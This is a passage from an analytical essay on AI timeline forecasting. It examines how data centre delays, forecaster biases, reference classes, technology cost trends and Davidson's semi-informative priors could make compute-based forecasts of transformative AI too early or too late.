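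Adding a year for each tenfold increase only once would give about 2032. Epoch AI gets a later date because the delays accumulate from step to step. That is reasonable if investors wait for results before committing more money, but companies can also start the next site before the last one has paid off. OpenAI was not cautious in 2026, when it committed to spending about $50 billion on computation that year, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But spending commitments can rise much faster than companies can finish buildings, and a new chip factory would still take years.

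Data centres can sometimes be completed quickly. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days by putting its chips in an existing warehouse. But few warehouses have enough power for a gigawatt data centre, and key electrical parts are scarce. Power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive in 2025, so a developer who orders one only when construction starts may finish the building long before it has electricity.

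### When a late site delays AI progress

An AI developer can often use a different data centre if one opens late, an option that passengers waiting for a new railway line don't have. Compute-based forecasts concern the largest training run by any company, so they depend on when the first suitable site opens anywhere. If three sites could each host the run and each had an independent 40% chance of opening late, there would be a 6.4% chance that all three were late.

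Project Jupiter's planned 2.2 GW is a little under a quarter of Stargate's total. If OpenAI can divide its work among the remaining sites, losing that share has the same effect as a 30% rise in the price of computation. A two-year delay in opening the site would therefore delay the forecast date by only 1.3 months if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or by 2.5 months if it grows 3.6-fold.

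Now suppose the training run needs all its chips in one place. Shackelford should have 2 GW by the end of 2028, when Epoch AI expected all of Project Jupiter in New Mexico to be ready. A run at Shackelford would take about 10% longer than one at Jupiter, or OpenAI could wait one month for algorithms to improve by the same amount, assuming a threefold gain a year. If Shackelford were late too, Saline's 1.4 GW would be enough after about five months of algorithmic progress. A two-year delay at Jupiter would delay the run by two years only if no other large site were available and algorithms stopped improving.

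Companies already shift capacity in this way. OpenAI moved the capacity it had planned for the Abilene expansion to other locations, and Microsoft took over the site OpenAI gave up. SpaceX rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected CoreWeave to reach its target of 1.7 GW by the end of 2026 despite delays at its supplier Core Scientific, because other sites were on time. When a developer does cancel an order for electrical equipment, the manufacturer can give the developer's place in the queue to the next buyer.

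A delay can still hurt one company badly without slowing the field. OpenAI was counting on having more computation than Anthropic, but Anthropic got the first gigawatt site. The delay mattered a great deal to OpenAI's competitive position, but its only effect on the field was to make another company more likely to have the most advanced model.

Other sites cannot make up for a delay that affects them all. Shackelford and Project Jupiter both depend on gas plants or fuel cells on a scale nobody has tried, and nearly every site competes for the same transformers, electricians and advanced chips. If shared shortages mean that the three sites in the earlier example are either all late or all on time, the chance of having no site on time is 40% rather than 6.4%. Shared shortages can also last for years, which lowers the growth rate.

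*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how much a lasting slowdown in the growth of computation would delay AI progress. In its model, halving that growth halves the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, or cuts it by about 45% if research also depends on the number of staff. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. The slowdown moved the projected date when AI completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and delayed the date when it completes them 80% of the time by seven years.

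The slowdown in that scenario comes from a spending plan rather than construction delays, but a lasting shortage of power or electrical transformers would have the same effect on computation. The four-year gap between the two scenarios is more informative than the dates, which are probably too late because the length of tasks AI can complete has since grown faster than the trend the model starts from. The gap is far longer than any delay in the table of cost overruns, and it could occur even if every data centre stayed within its budget.

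## Whether the causes of overruns act on AI forecasters

A developer seeking a permit or a loan for a data centre is in much the same position as a city bidding for a railway. Both need someone else to approve the project, and forecasting a low cost or an early opening date makes approval more likely. Most people who forecast transformative AI are in a different position. Some run companies that are trying to build it, and others study the question for a research group or a charity without building anything.

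### Who gains from a low figure

Strategic misrepresentation requires a forecaster who benefits when others expect a low cost or an early date, and data centre developers fit that description best. The developers of Project Jupiter estimated each gas plant's emissions at just below the threshold for a stricter permit, while state regulators calculated much higher figures. DataOne promised to deliver the first part of its New Jersey site in less than half the time it took. Nobody has shown that the developers in either case knew their figures were wrong, but they had a reason to prefer them.

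Developers have less freedom to mislead than cities do. A city that wins a national grant can leave the national government to pay much of the overrun, but a developer's lenders and tenants risk their own money. Investors negotiated for months before financing the Saline campus, and Oracle sought protection from paying rent if Project Jupiter opened late. Developers are therefore more likely to mislead in press releases and permit applications than in the budgets that lenders examine.

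Independent researchers who forecast AI are mostly not seeking approval for a project. Open Philanthropy commissioned Cotra's report, and Astral Codex Ten expected it to affect millions of dollars in grants, but Cotra was not asking anyone to approve the project whose cost she estimated. If money had swayed her, she would probably have forecast an earlier date, since the case for spending on AI risk is stronger when AI is close. The growth rates she assumed turned out to be too slow, which made her date later, so this motive cannot explain her error.

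### Company leaders' early dates

Leaders of AI companies gain from predicting early dates, because investors and recruits are more interested in a company that expects to build something enormously valuable within a few years. Anthropic's forecast is the easiest to test. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027.

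Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, proposes testing Anthropic's forecast by whether AI can carry on AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would, by the start of July 2027. Redwood gave the forecast about a 6% chance, mainly because METR's trend pointed to AI completing software tasks of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. The best models reached roughly that level by July 2026, so the trend underestimated progress. The forecast was still unresolved in December 2026.

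One of Anthropic's shorter-term forecasts was wrong. Dario Amodei, its CEO, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not happened, though AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to their projects.

Strategic misrepresentation would explain only part of this behaviour. Investors cannot easily check a date two years away, and a company can raise and spend a great deal of money before then. But a leader who wanted only the benefits would probably choose a vaguer target or a later date. Honest belief explains the early dates equally well, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to start AI companies. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, notes that these leaders are bullish and want funding, but have also been among the most accurate about recent progress. 80,000 Hours guesses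 that they are too early by perhaps only a few years.

A compute-based forecast may use the companies' spending plans, though it does not use these dates. The growth rates in Astral Codex Ten's review are based partly on AI companies' plans for the next few years, and Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections. Misrepresentation can enter a forecast most directly through such plans. If a company exaggerates them to impress investors, the forecaster's growth factor will be too high and the forecast date too early.

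### Forecasting one's own project

The planning fallacy mainly affects people who forecast their own work. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, cite evidence that people who are not directly involved in a project estimate its length quite well. Cotra and Davidson were forecasting other people's work, and they extrapolated measured trends instead of adding up the steps of a plan.

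Compute-based forecasts can still leave out steps. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from money and hard work, from insight, which nobody can schedule. These forecasts treat AI as grind. If AI also needs new ideas that take longer to arrive than the computing power, the forecast date will be too early, for much the same reason that a project estimate is too low when the planner leaves out things that could go wrong.

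In predictions that AI Impacts analysed, the median researcher trying to build AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* offers the planning fallacy as one explanation. AGI researchers might also know more, or optimists might be more likely to join the field. The data cannot separate these explanations, so two decades is best read as an upper limit on the effect of the planning fallacy.

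Developers have an advantage over both groups because they find out within a year or two whether a schedule was right. Nobody who forecasts transformative AI gets that feedback. The lack of feedback lets errors last longer, but it doesn't bias forecasts toward early or late dates.

### Do forecasters place AI within their own lifetimes?

Hope could also bias a forecast. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict an exciting technology for about the latest date they could live to enjoy it. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Pattie Maes of MIT, who collected public predictions of uploading, or copying a mind into a computer. Maes compared each date with the year when the predictor would turn 70 and reportedly found that they matched, but nobody kept the data.

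Armstrong and Sotala tested the law for human-level AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a usable date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could also estimate when the predictor would die.

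If the law held, most predicted dates would be close to the predictor's death. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of it. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after, about 17% would have fallen in that ten-year window, which is about three fewer predictions.

A weaker version of the law would require only that people expect AI before they die. In *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier post on the same data, Sotala assumed a life expectancy of 80 and found that 31 of 65 predictions met this condition. When he counted each person once, fewer than half of the predictors (19 of 46) expected to see human-level AI.

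AI Impacts later reanalysed the data after removing duplicates and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). Under the law, a 60-year-old should expect AI about 30 years sooner than a 30-year-old does, so age and predicted waiting time should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts suggests that the law may still hold for predictions about uploading, which could save the predictor's life directly.

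Armstrong and Sotala found better support for a tendency to predict AI in 16 to 25 years, as 34 of the 95 predictions did. One proposed explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant, but too late for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the forecaster's career.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the finding in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the result to a spreadsheet mistake, which Armstrong and Sotala both accepted. They had treated a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority as if it recorded whether the predictor was an expert, so Moravec and Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups.

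When Armstrong then compared predictions by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The samples were very small, but the correction undermines the claim that expertise makes no difference. The mistake does not affect the count of 34 predictions in the 16-to-25-year range, which includes both groups.

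A forecaster who always places AI about 20 years away can err in either direction. They would have predicted 1990 in 1970, which was too early, and 2040 in 2020, which will be too late if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Cotra's median of 2050, citing "Platt's law", a joke that AI is always 30 years away.

### Pressure towards late dates

In 2020, anyone who expected transformative AI within ten years risked sounding extreme. Karnofsky's account shows how caution can affect a forecast. He thought Cotra's model was more likely to predict too late a date for transformative AI than too early a one, but he kept his best guess close to the model's because he preferred to err on the "conservative" side and thought the burden of proof lay with people making surprising claims.

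Karnofsky used "conservative" to mean a later date. A reader objected that for someone preparing for a danger, the conservative assumption is that it comes soon. Karnofsky's habit would help in planning a railway, since planners usually allow too little time. But a forecaster who has already added years out of caution has partly corrected for overruns, so adding the full correction would count that part twice.

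In December 2025, Yudkowsky made a broader accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, writing that Open Philanthropy had arrived at its late dates invalidly, promoted them in public and let them control its funding. In the discussion that followed, he said that the organisation's contest for critiques of its views had given all its prize money to people who argued for later dates and lower risk.

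In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one person recalled a private talk in 2018 whose hosts, both close to Open Philanthropy, took early dates for transformative AI seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. If this account is accurate, some forecasts of early dates never reached the public, though embarrassment was not the reason.

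Someone who had worked on Davidson's model replied that its basic argument existed by December 2021, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT made early dates respectable. Another reply compared Cotra with the superforecasters, who in 2022 expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025, which was much closer to the actual cost. If Open Philanthropy's culture caused the late dates, it is hard to see why people outside it expected even slower progress. Yudkowsky answered that the superforecasters could have sensed which kind of disagreement the organisation would welcome. That is possible, but the same explanation could fit almost any result.

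A reader of Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review suggested that "social pressures and vibes" had more or less determined Cotra's answer in advance, through ordinary motivated reasoning rather than deceit. The reader argued that if Cotra had started by assuming faster algorithmic progress, she would have changed another input until the date looked reasonable again. As evidence, the reader noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as general opinion, although Cotra attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation.

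One reply was that Cotra had little choice about the input that caused most of the error. Hernandez and Brown's study was almost the only suitable measurement, and her date would still have been much too late if she had adjusted their rate up instead of down. Most of the gap did come from the measured rate rather than her adjustment. She had also acknowledged that this input was uncertain.

The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 revision changed about five things, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. So in 2020 she could have reached an earlier date in other ways. This shows that social pressure could have affected the result, but not that it did, and the reader admitted that the idea was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

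Astral Codex Ten lists the motives that critics routinely attribute to AI forecasters, such as wanting to build hype, to frighten people, to predict AGI late enough that nobody can check, or to predict it early enough that they can live forever. Critics can find a motive for any date, so a motive is weak evidence of bias unless it visibly changed an input to the forecast. Karnofsky comes closest to such a case, because he said that he preferred to err late and gave his reason.

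### Which forecasts people write and remember

Published forecasts would be a biased sample even if every forecaster were unbiased. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and publishers have more reason to print what they write. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, while the others may leave it out.

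The way researchers collect predictions can add to the bias. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection of predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's. Surveys avoid much of this problem because every respondent answers the same question. By comparing surveys with public statements, AI Impacts estimated that these biases shift the median published date earlier by less than a decade.

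The oldest predictions show a larger difference between public statements and survey answers. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that all six public predictions from before 1980 expected AI in less than 30 years, but the median answer in Michie's 1973 survey of 63 people was 50 years. The survey apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, so the true median may have been lower. Still, the public statements alone would make early researchers seem more optimistic than they were.

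Optimists are also more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 41 public predictions since 2000, including 13 by AGI researchers, who as a group predicted earlier dates than the other forecasters. Quoting these predictions as the view of "experts" gives a lot of weight to a small and unusually optimistic group.

Selection also distorts the record of failures. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 failed predictions had about the same range of waiting times as the whole collection, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes. AI Impacts rejects this inference because predictions with short waiting times fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, every ten-year prediction would have failed, along with two-thirds of the 20-year ones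 and one-third of the 30-year ones. Ten-year predictions would make up half of the failures but a third of all predictions.

Until AI arrives, the only errors this record can show are forecasts that were too early, because nobody can yet prove that a forecast of, say, 2090 is too late. A long list of failed early dates therefore does not show that forecasters usually predict AI too early.

Predictions about AI's abilities in a particular year avoid this problem, because they can turn out too high or too low. *2025 in AI predictions* checks forecasts about 2025 made between 2023 and 2025, and finds that most overestimated progress, the opposite of Cotra's error with growth rates. But the compiler prefers specific, short-term predictions and collects whichever are convenient, so the sample may favour bold ones.

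### What each cause predicts

The definition of a forecast's target can change, much as a project's scope can. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that people had redefined AGI to mean something at least as capable as a human because language models were less exciting than they had expected. Scoring an old forecast against a stricter definition creates an overrun. A company leader could hide an overrun by loosening the definition to meet a date. Cotra's threshold, a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, makes both harder. Data centre developers change the physical project, as when Project Jupiter replaced its gas turbines with fuel cells.

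Forecasters can also create an overrun by publishing the most likely date if readers mistake it for the average. The average is later because transformative AI could arrive decades after the most likely year, but only a few years before it. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, has this problem. In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one contributor described 2027 as roughly the most likely year, not a confident prediction. Cotra avoided this by publishing a median and a full distribution.

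The table gives the direction of each effect where the cause operates.

| Cause | Independent researchers | AI company leaders | Data centre developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Overrun if the model omits slow steps | Overrun | Overrun |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Neither | Overrun | Overrun, mainly against public figures |
| Hope of living to see AI | Neither | Neither, on the evidence so far | Neither |
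| Reluctance to sound extreme | Underrun | Neither | Neither |
| Selection | Overrun in public statements, usually under a decade | Overrun | Overrun if clients choose the earliest date |
| Change of scope | Neither if the definition is fixed | Either | Overrun |
| Most likely date taken for the average | Neither for Cotra, overrun for some scenarios | Overrun | Overrun |

The causes that affect developers are the best documented, but they matter least to a compute-based forecast, because even a large overrun on buildings barely changes the forecast date. Cotra's cautious choices about algorithms and cheap training runs each changed the date by several years. She gave technical reasons for both choices, and nobody has shown that social pressure influenced either.

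## Which past cases are comparable

Knowing why a forecast might be wrong shows the likely direction of the error but not its size. To estimate the size, a forecaster can take an outside view, which means collecting similar past cases (a reference class), measuring how wrong their forecasts were and correcting the new forecast accordingly. Choosing a reference class is difficult because every case belongs to many classes.

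How much a developer should adjust a new solar farm's budget depends on which past projects it is compared with. Grist (2014) describes a study by Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues of 401 electricity projects in 57 countries, which overran their budgets by 66% on average. The solar farms among them overran by only 1%. A developer who used all the projects as a guide would raise the budget by two-thirds, while one who used only the solar farms would barely change it. A budget written years in advance may even be too high, because solar panels keep getting cheaper. In Sovacool's data, delays went with higher costs for dams and nuclear plants but lower costs for solar farms, probably because panel prices fell while the developers waited.

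Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His advice works for solar farms, many of which have been built. But nobody has yet built transformative AI, so the narrowest class is empty, and the cases in any broader class resemble a compute-based forecast only in some respects.

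### Construction and IT projects

Construction megaprojects have the best record of estimates checked against outcomes, and most of those estimates were too low. But a railway estimate covers one client's project, whereas Cotra forecast what the leading developer anywhere could afford. Railway builders, unlike AI developers, also cannot expect the price of their main input to fall by a third every year.

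It is unclear which kind of construction project data centres most resemble. A gigawatt data centre is similar in size to the nuclear plants in Sovacool's data, which had an average capacity of 987 megawatts. The solar farms averaged only 39 megawatts, but the largest data centres resemble them in design, since a solar farm consists of many copies of one unit and these data centres repeat the same building several times. Matching by size gives a very different correction from matching by design, because nuclear reactors had an average cost overrun of 117%.

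IT projects seem closer to AI, since both involve software whose parts depend on one another. If the compute requirement overran by the IT average, the forecast date would slip by only a few months. The fat tail of IT overruns is more relevant, because it is a reason to take very large errors in the requirement seriously. The comparison is limited, though, because IT clients usually want a kind of system that other organisations already have, and nobody has yet built a transformative model.

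### Research programmes with an uncertain goal

Some research programmes set out to do something that nobody had done before, as AI developers do. Their results vary enormously.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the genome in 15 years for $3 billion. It finished in 2003, more than two years early, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Sequencing became much cheaper during the project, which helped it just as cheaper chips help an AI developer. The researchers left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read, and others filled those gaps only in 2022. Still, the genome has a known length, so the planners could count how much work remained.

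The Apollo programme met President Kennedy's deadline by landing people on the Moon before 1970. Its cost overrun depends on which estimate is the baseline. NASA's staff reportedly expected a cost of $10 billion to $12 billion, and its head, James Webb, raised this to $20 billion before giving it to politicians. The programme cost about $25 billion, which is roughly 25% more than Webb's figure and more than double his staff's.

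Fusion power has gone much worse. In 1976 American planners expected a demonstration power plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on government funding. The government spent less than any of those schedules required, so the forecast, like Moravec's first, was never properly tested. ITER, an international fusion experiment in France, provides a better test because governments did pay for it. When the partners signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to start the machine in 2016 for about €5 billion. In 2024 its managers set a start date of 2034, and the cost has passed €20 billion. They now plan to start with a more complete machine, so part of the delay comes from a change of scope.

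Three programmes are too few to give a reliable average, and people remember some programmes better than others. *Megaproject management*, a summary of one of Flyvbjerg's papers, notes that writers often cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo as positive examples. Cotra used the same two to set the spending ceiling. A research programme that fails early may never become famous enough to appear in such a list.

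### Technologies that keep getting cheaper

Computation has been getting cheaper for decades, as have solar panels and batteries. Forecasters have often overestimated the future costs of such technologies, which is the opposite of the error railway planners make.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of the cost of solar power systems from nine teams of modellers. On average, the teams projected that costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of 6% or more. Costs fell by 15% a year. By 2020, the average projection was nearly four times the real cost. At 2.6% a year, costs would not have fallen as far as they did until about 2072, half a century later.

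Modellers call their solar cost figures projections because they do not intend them as forecasts, but the figures inform climate policy. Way and colleagues identify one reason the figures were too high. Many models set a floor below which costs cannot fall and limit how fast companies can install new equipment. Real costs repeatedly fell below the floors. Both constraints can only make solar power look more expensive, so they bias the projections upward even if each modeller chose them in good faith. Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress have the same one-sided effect on her forecast.

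Enthusiasts also underestimated how much the cost of solar power would fall. In *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (2020), the technology writer Naam found that solar electricity cost less than a quarter of what the International Energy Agency had forecast in 2010, and less than half of what he himself had forecast in 2011.

In a broader test, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They also ran four statistical models using only the data available at earlier dates. Some models extrapolated costs over time, and others assumed that costs fall as companies install more equipment. The models did better overall, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges. For five of the six technologies,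 the middle forecasts from both experts and models were too high, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

This is good evidence of an underrun, but it is weaker than five results out of six would suggest. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, and the same policies and markets affected all six technologies, so the errors were not independent. For wind power, Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* calls the recent fall in costs "an historical anomaly". Agreement between different models is not reassuring either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on time and those based on production usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

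### How far a trend can be trusted

A forecaster who only extends a trend has no obvious reason to err in one direction more than the other, but can still be far off. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far off such forecasts are. From many past dates, they extended the cost trend of the previous few years and compared the result with what happened. They made more than 6,000 of these forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to beer.

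In their basic model, the logarithm of the price changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. If the forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and looks h years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The term h comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term h²/m comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows faster as the forecaster looks further ahead. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) appears because the forecaster must also estimate K.

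Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. In their fitted line, the size of the shocks, K, equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of the price. The price performance of computation improves 1.49-fold a year, which gives a K of about 0.32. With 20 years of data, a forecast ten years ahead would typically be wrong by a factor of 3.7 in either direction. In a compute-based forecast, that error would move the forecast date by about seven months if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and by a year if it grows 3.6-fold. The real error could be larger, because shocks in one year tend to carry over into the next.

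These results apply only to technologies that were improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. For several decades, American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Nuclear and solar power both came into use in the late 1950s, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which of them would stay in the sample. Way and colleagues add that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

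AI belongs among the technologies with falling costs, at least for running models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. On a logarithmic scale, AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did and six times as fast as computation.

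The figure depends on what one measures and when. The cost of achieving a score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall. Another suggested that the cost of finished work falls more slowly because people still have to check it. In any case, a fall in the price of using a model cannot be used as the growth factor in a compute-based forecast. The estimate also does not show how wrong earlier forecasts were, because it does not compare what happened with a prediction.

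### When there are hardly any precedents

Analysts of nuclear waste storage have also had to find a reference class for something almost nobody has built. Switzerland plans to bury its waste deep underground, and no finished project elsewhere is similar enough to show what this will cost. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) draws on 22 waste storage projects for which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects found usable cost data, 11 for high-level waste and 11 for less radioactive waste. The consultancy used statistics to test whether the overruns on these projects were closer to those of nuclear power stations or those of mines.

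| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Median cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| High-level waste storage | 11 | 40% |
| Low- and intermediate-level waste storage | 11 | 73% |
| New nuclear reactors | 194 | 68% |
| Underground mines deeper than 100 metres | 11 | 33% |
| Underground mines deeper than 300 metres | 20 | 0% |

The analysts found no statistically significant difference in overruns between the two kinds of waste storage and the reactors, so they combined all 216 nuclear projects. They left out the mines, which as a group overran significantly less. Based on the nuclear projects, the Swiss estimate would need to rise by 67% for an even chance of staying within budget, or by 202% for an 80% chance. If the analysts had used the deep mines instead, the increase for an even chance would have been zero.

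The method is better than choosing by intuition, because the data could have ruled the reactors out. But with only 11 projects in a group, a test can easily miss a real difference. The same test also found no significant difference between the shallower mines and either kind of waste storage, so it did not show that storage projects are more like reactors than like those mines. Reactors make up 90% of the final class, so the correction is based mostly on them. The Swiss Energy Foundation, which commissioned the study, had already called for a 100% surcharge, so it had an interest in the result.

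A second approach matches a new technology to older ones with similar characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues that asked experts how complex a technology is and how much it must be customized for each customer. The researchers then used the record of technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast the new technology's cost would fall. When they tried this on wind power and two kinds of solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. Experts seem to be better at judging a technology's complexity than at predicting its price.

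Both methods need outcomes from at least a few related cases. An AI forecaster has such outcomes for chips and buildings, but not for the computation needed to train a transformative model.

### An outside view without a compute requirement

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson forecast AGI without estimating how much compute it would require. He defined AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about AGI timelines if they knew when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it had not yet produced AGI.

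In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first year, the forecaster gives success a probability of 1/X. After n years without success, the probability for the next year is

1/(X + n)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a first-year chance of 1 in 100, which falls to 1 in 200 after 100 failed years. A forecaster who was more confident in the original estimate would lower it less. The chance of at least one success in the next k years is

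1 − (X + n − 1)/(X + n + k − 1)

Davidson counted from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, so 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020. If the chance of AGI in the first year is set at 1 in 300, the chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's older rule of succession sets the first-year chance at 1 in 2. Under this rule, the people at Dartmouth would have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson rejected the rule for that reason. The table shows how the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, depends on the first-year chance and the start date. The 2012 row counts from AlexNet.

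| Research begins | First-year chance 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| 2012 | 64% | 13% | 5% |

A later start leaves fewer failures to learn from, which raises the probability. The effect is large under Laplace's rule but small if the forecaster thought from the beginning that AGI would be hard. The first-year chance therefore matters most, and Davidson had to estimate it from reference classes that included ambitious technologies a scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. He called the choice highly subjective, so his method does not avoid the reference class problem. One reader objected in the replies to *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning.

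Davidson also tried treating each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a trial, instead of each year. Computation was growing quickly, so there would be many trials by 2036, and the central estimate rose from 4% to 15%. This version still doesn't estimate how much computation is enough. Davidson combined several versions to get 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

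The version that counts years doesn't account for progress in what AI can do. If 2026 ends without AGI, the first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives only a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, less than it gave for the same date in 2020, although AI has improved greatly since then. Davidson acknowledged that the method leaves out evidence about how close AGI is, and meant its result as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence. The method helps to rebut the claim that decades of failure make AGI almost impossible in the near future, but it gives little reason to move a compute-based forecast by any particular number of years.

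### The dispute over the term "outside view"

Epoch AI calls Davidson's report an outside view and Cotra's an inside view, because Cotra modelled what AI development needs. But Cotra also extrapolated price trends, which many people would call an outside view.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in the 2021 post *Taboo "Outside View"* that people should stop using the term "outside view". He listed the different things they used it to mean, such as counting how often something happened in similar cases, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or simply distrusting a conclusion that sounds strange. The research that gave the outside view its good reputation mostly concerned reference classes with real statistics. In his view, people trusted the other methods because they shared the name, and could use the label to make a loose analogy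 sound rigorous.

Defenders of base rates, the frequencies of outcomes in past cases, reply that a vague word is no reason to ignore those cases. They argue that the planning fallacy is real and that even a rough comparison can expose it. If some people give weak analogies too much weight, the remedy is to argue about the weight. The energy forecasts support part of this reply, since extending simple trends gave more accurate predictions than the experts did. However, that result supports extending a measured trend, not every method on Kokotajlo's list.

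Kokotajlo's objection is particularly strong for compute-based forecasts. A person can conclude that the forecast date is too early by comparing AI with railways, or too late by comparing it with solar panels. Both comparisons are outside views, so the term gives no reason to prefer either conclusion. Forecasters who appeal to past cases should therefore name them, say how many there are, and say whether anyone scored the forecasts made about them. Construction projects and technologies with falling costs meet that standard, but a handful of famous research programmes do not.

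### A class for each component

These classes need not compete, because a compute-based forecast has several components and each can have its own class.

| Component | Closest past cases | Usual error in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Technologies with long records of falling costs | Underrun in recent energy forecasts; either direction for simple trends |
| Algorithmic efficiency | The same technologies, less closely | Probably underrun |
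| Spending on training | Rapid growth in the use of solar and nuclear power | Either |
| Data centre construction | Construction projects, especially those with repeated units | Overrun |
| Compute requirement | Research programmes with an uncertain goal | Unknown |

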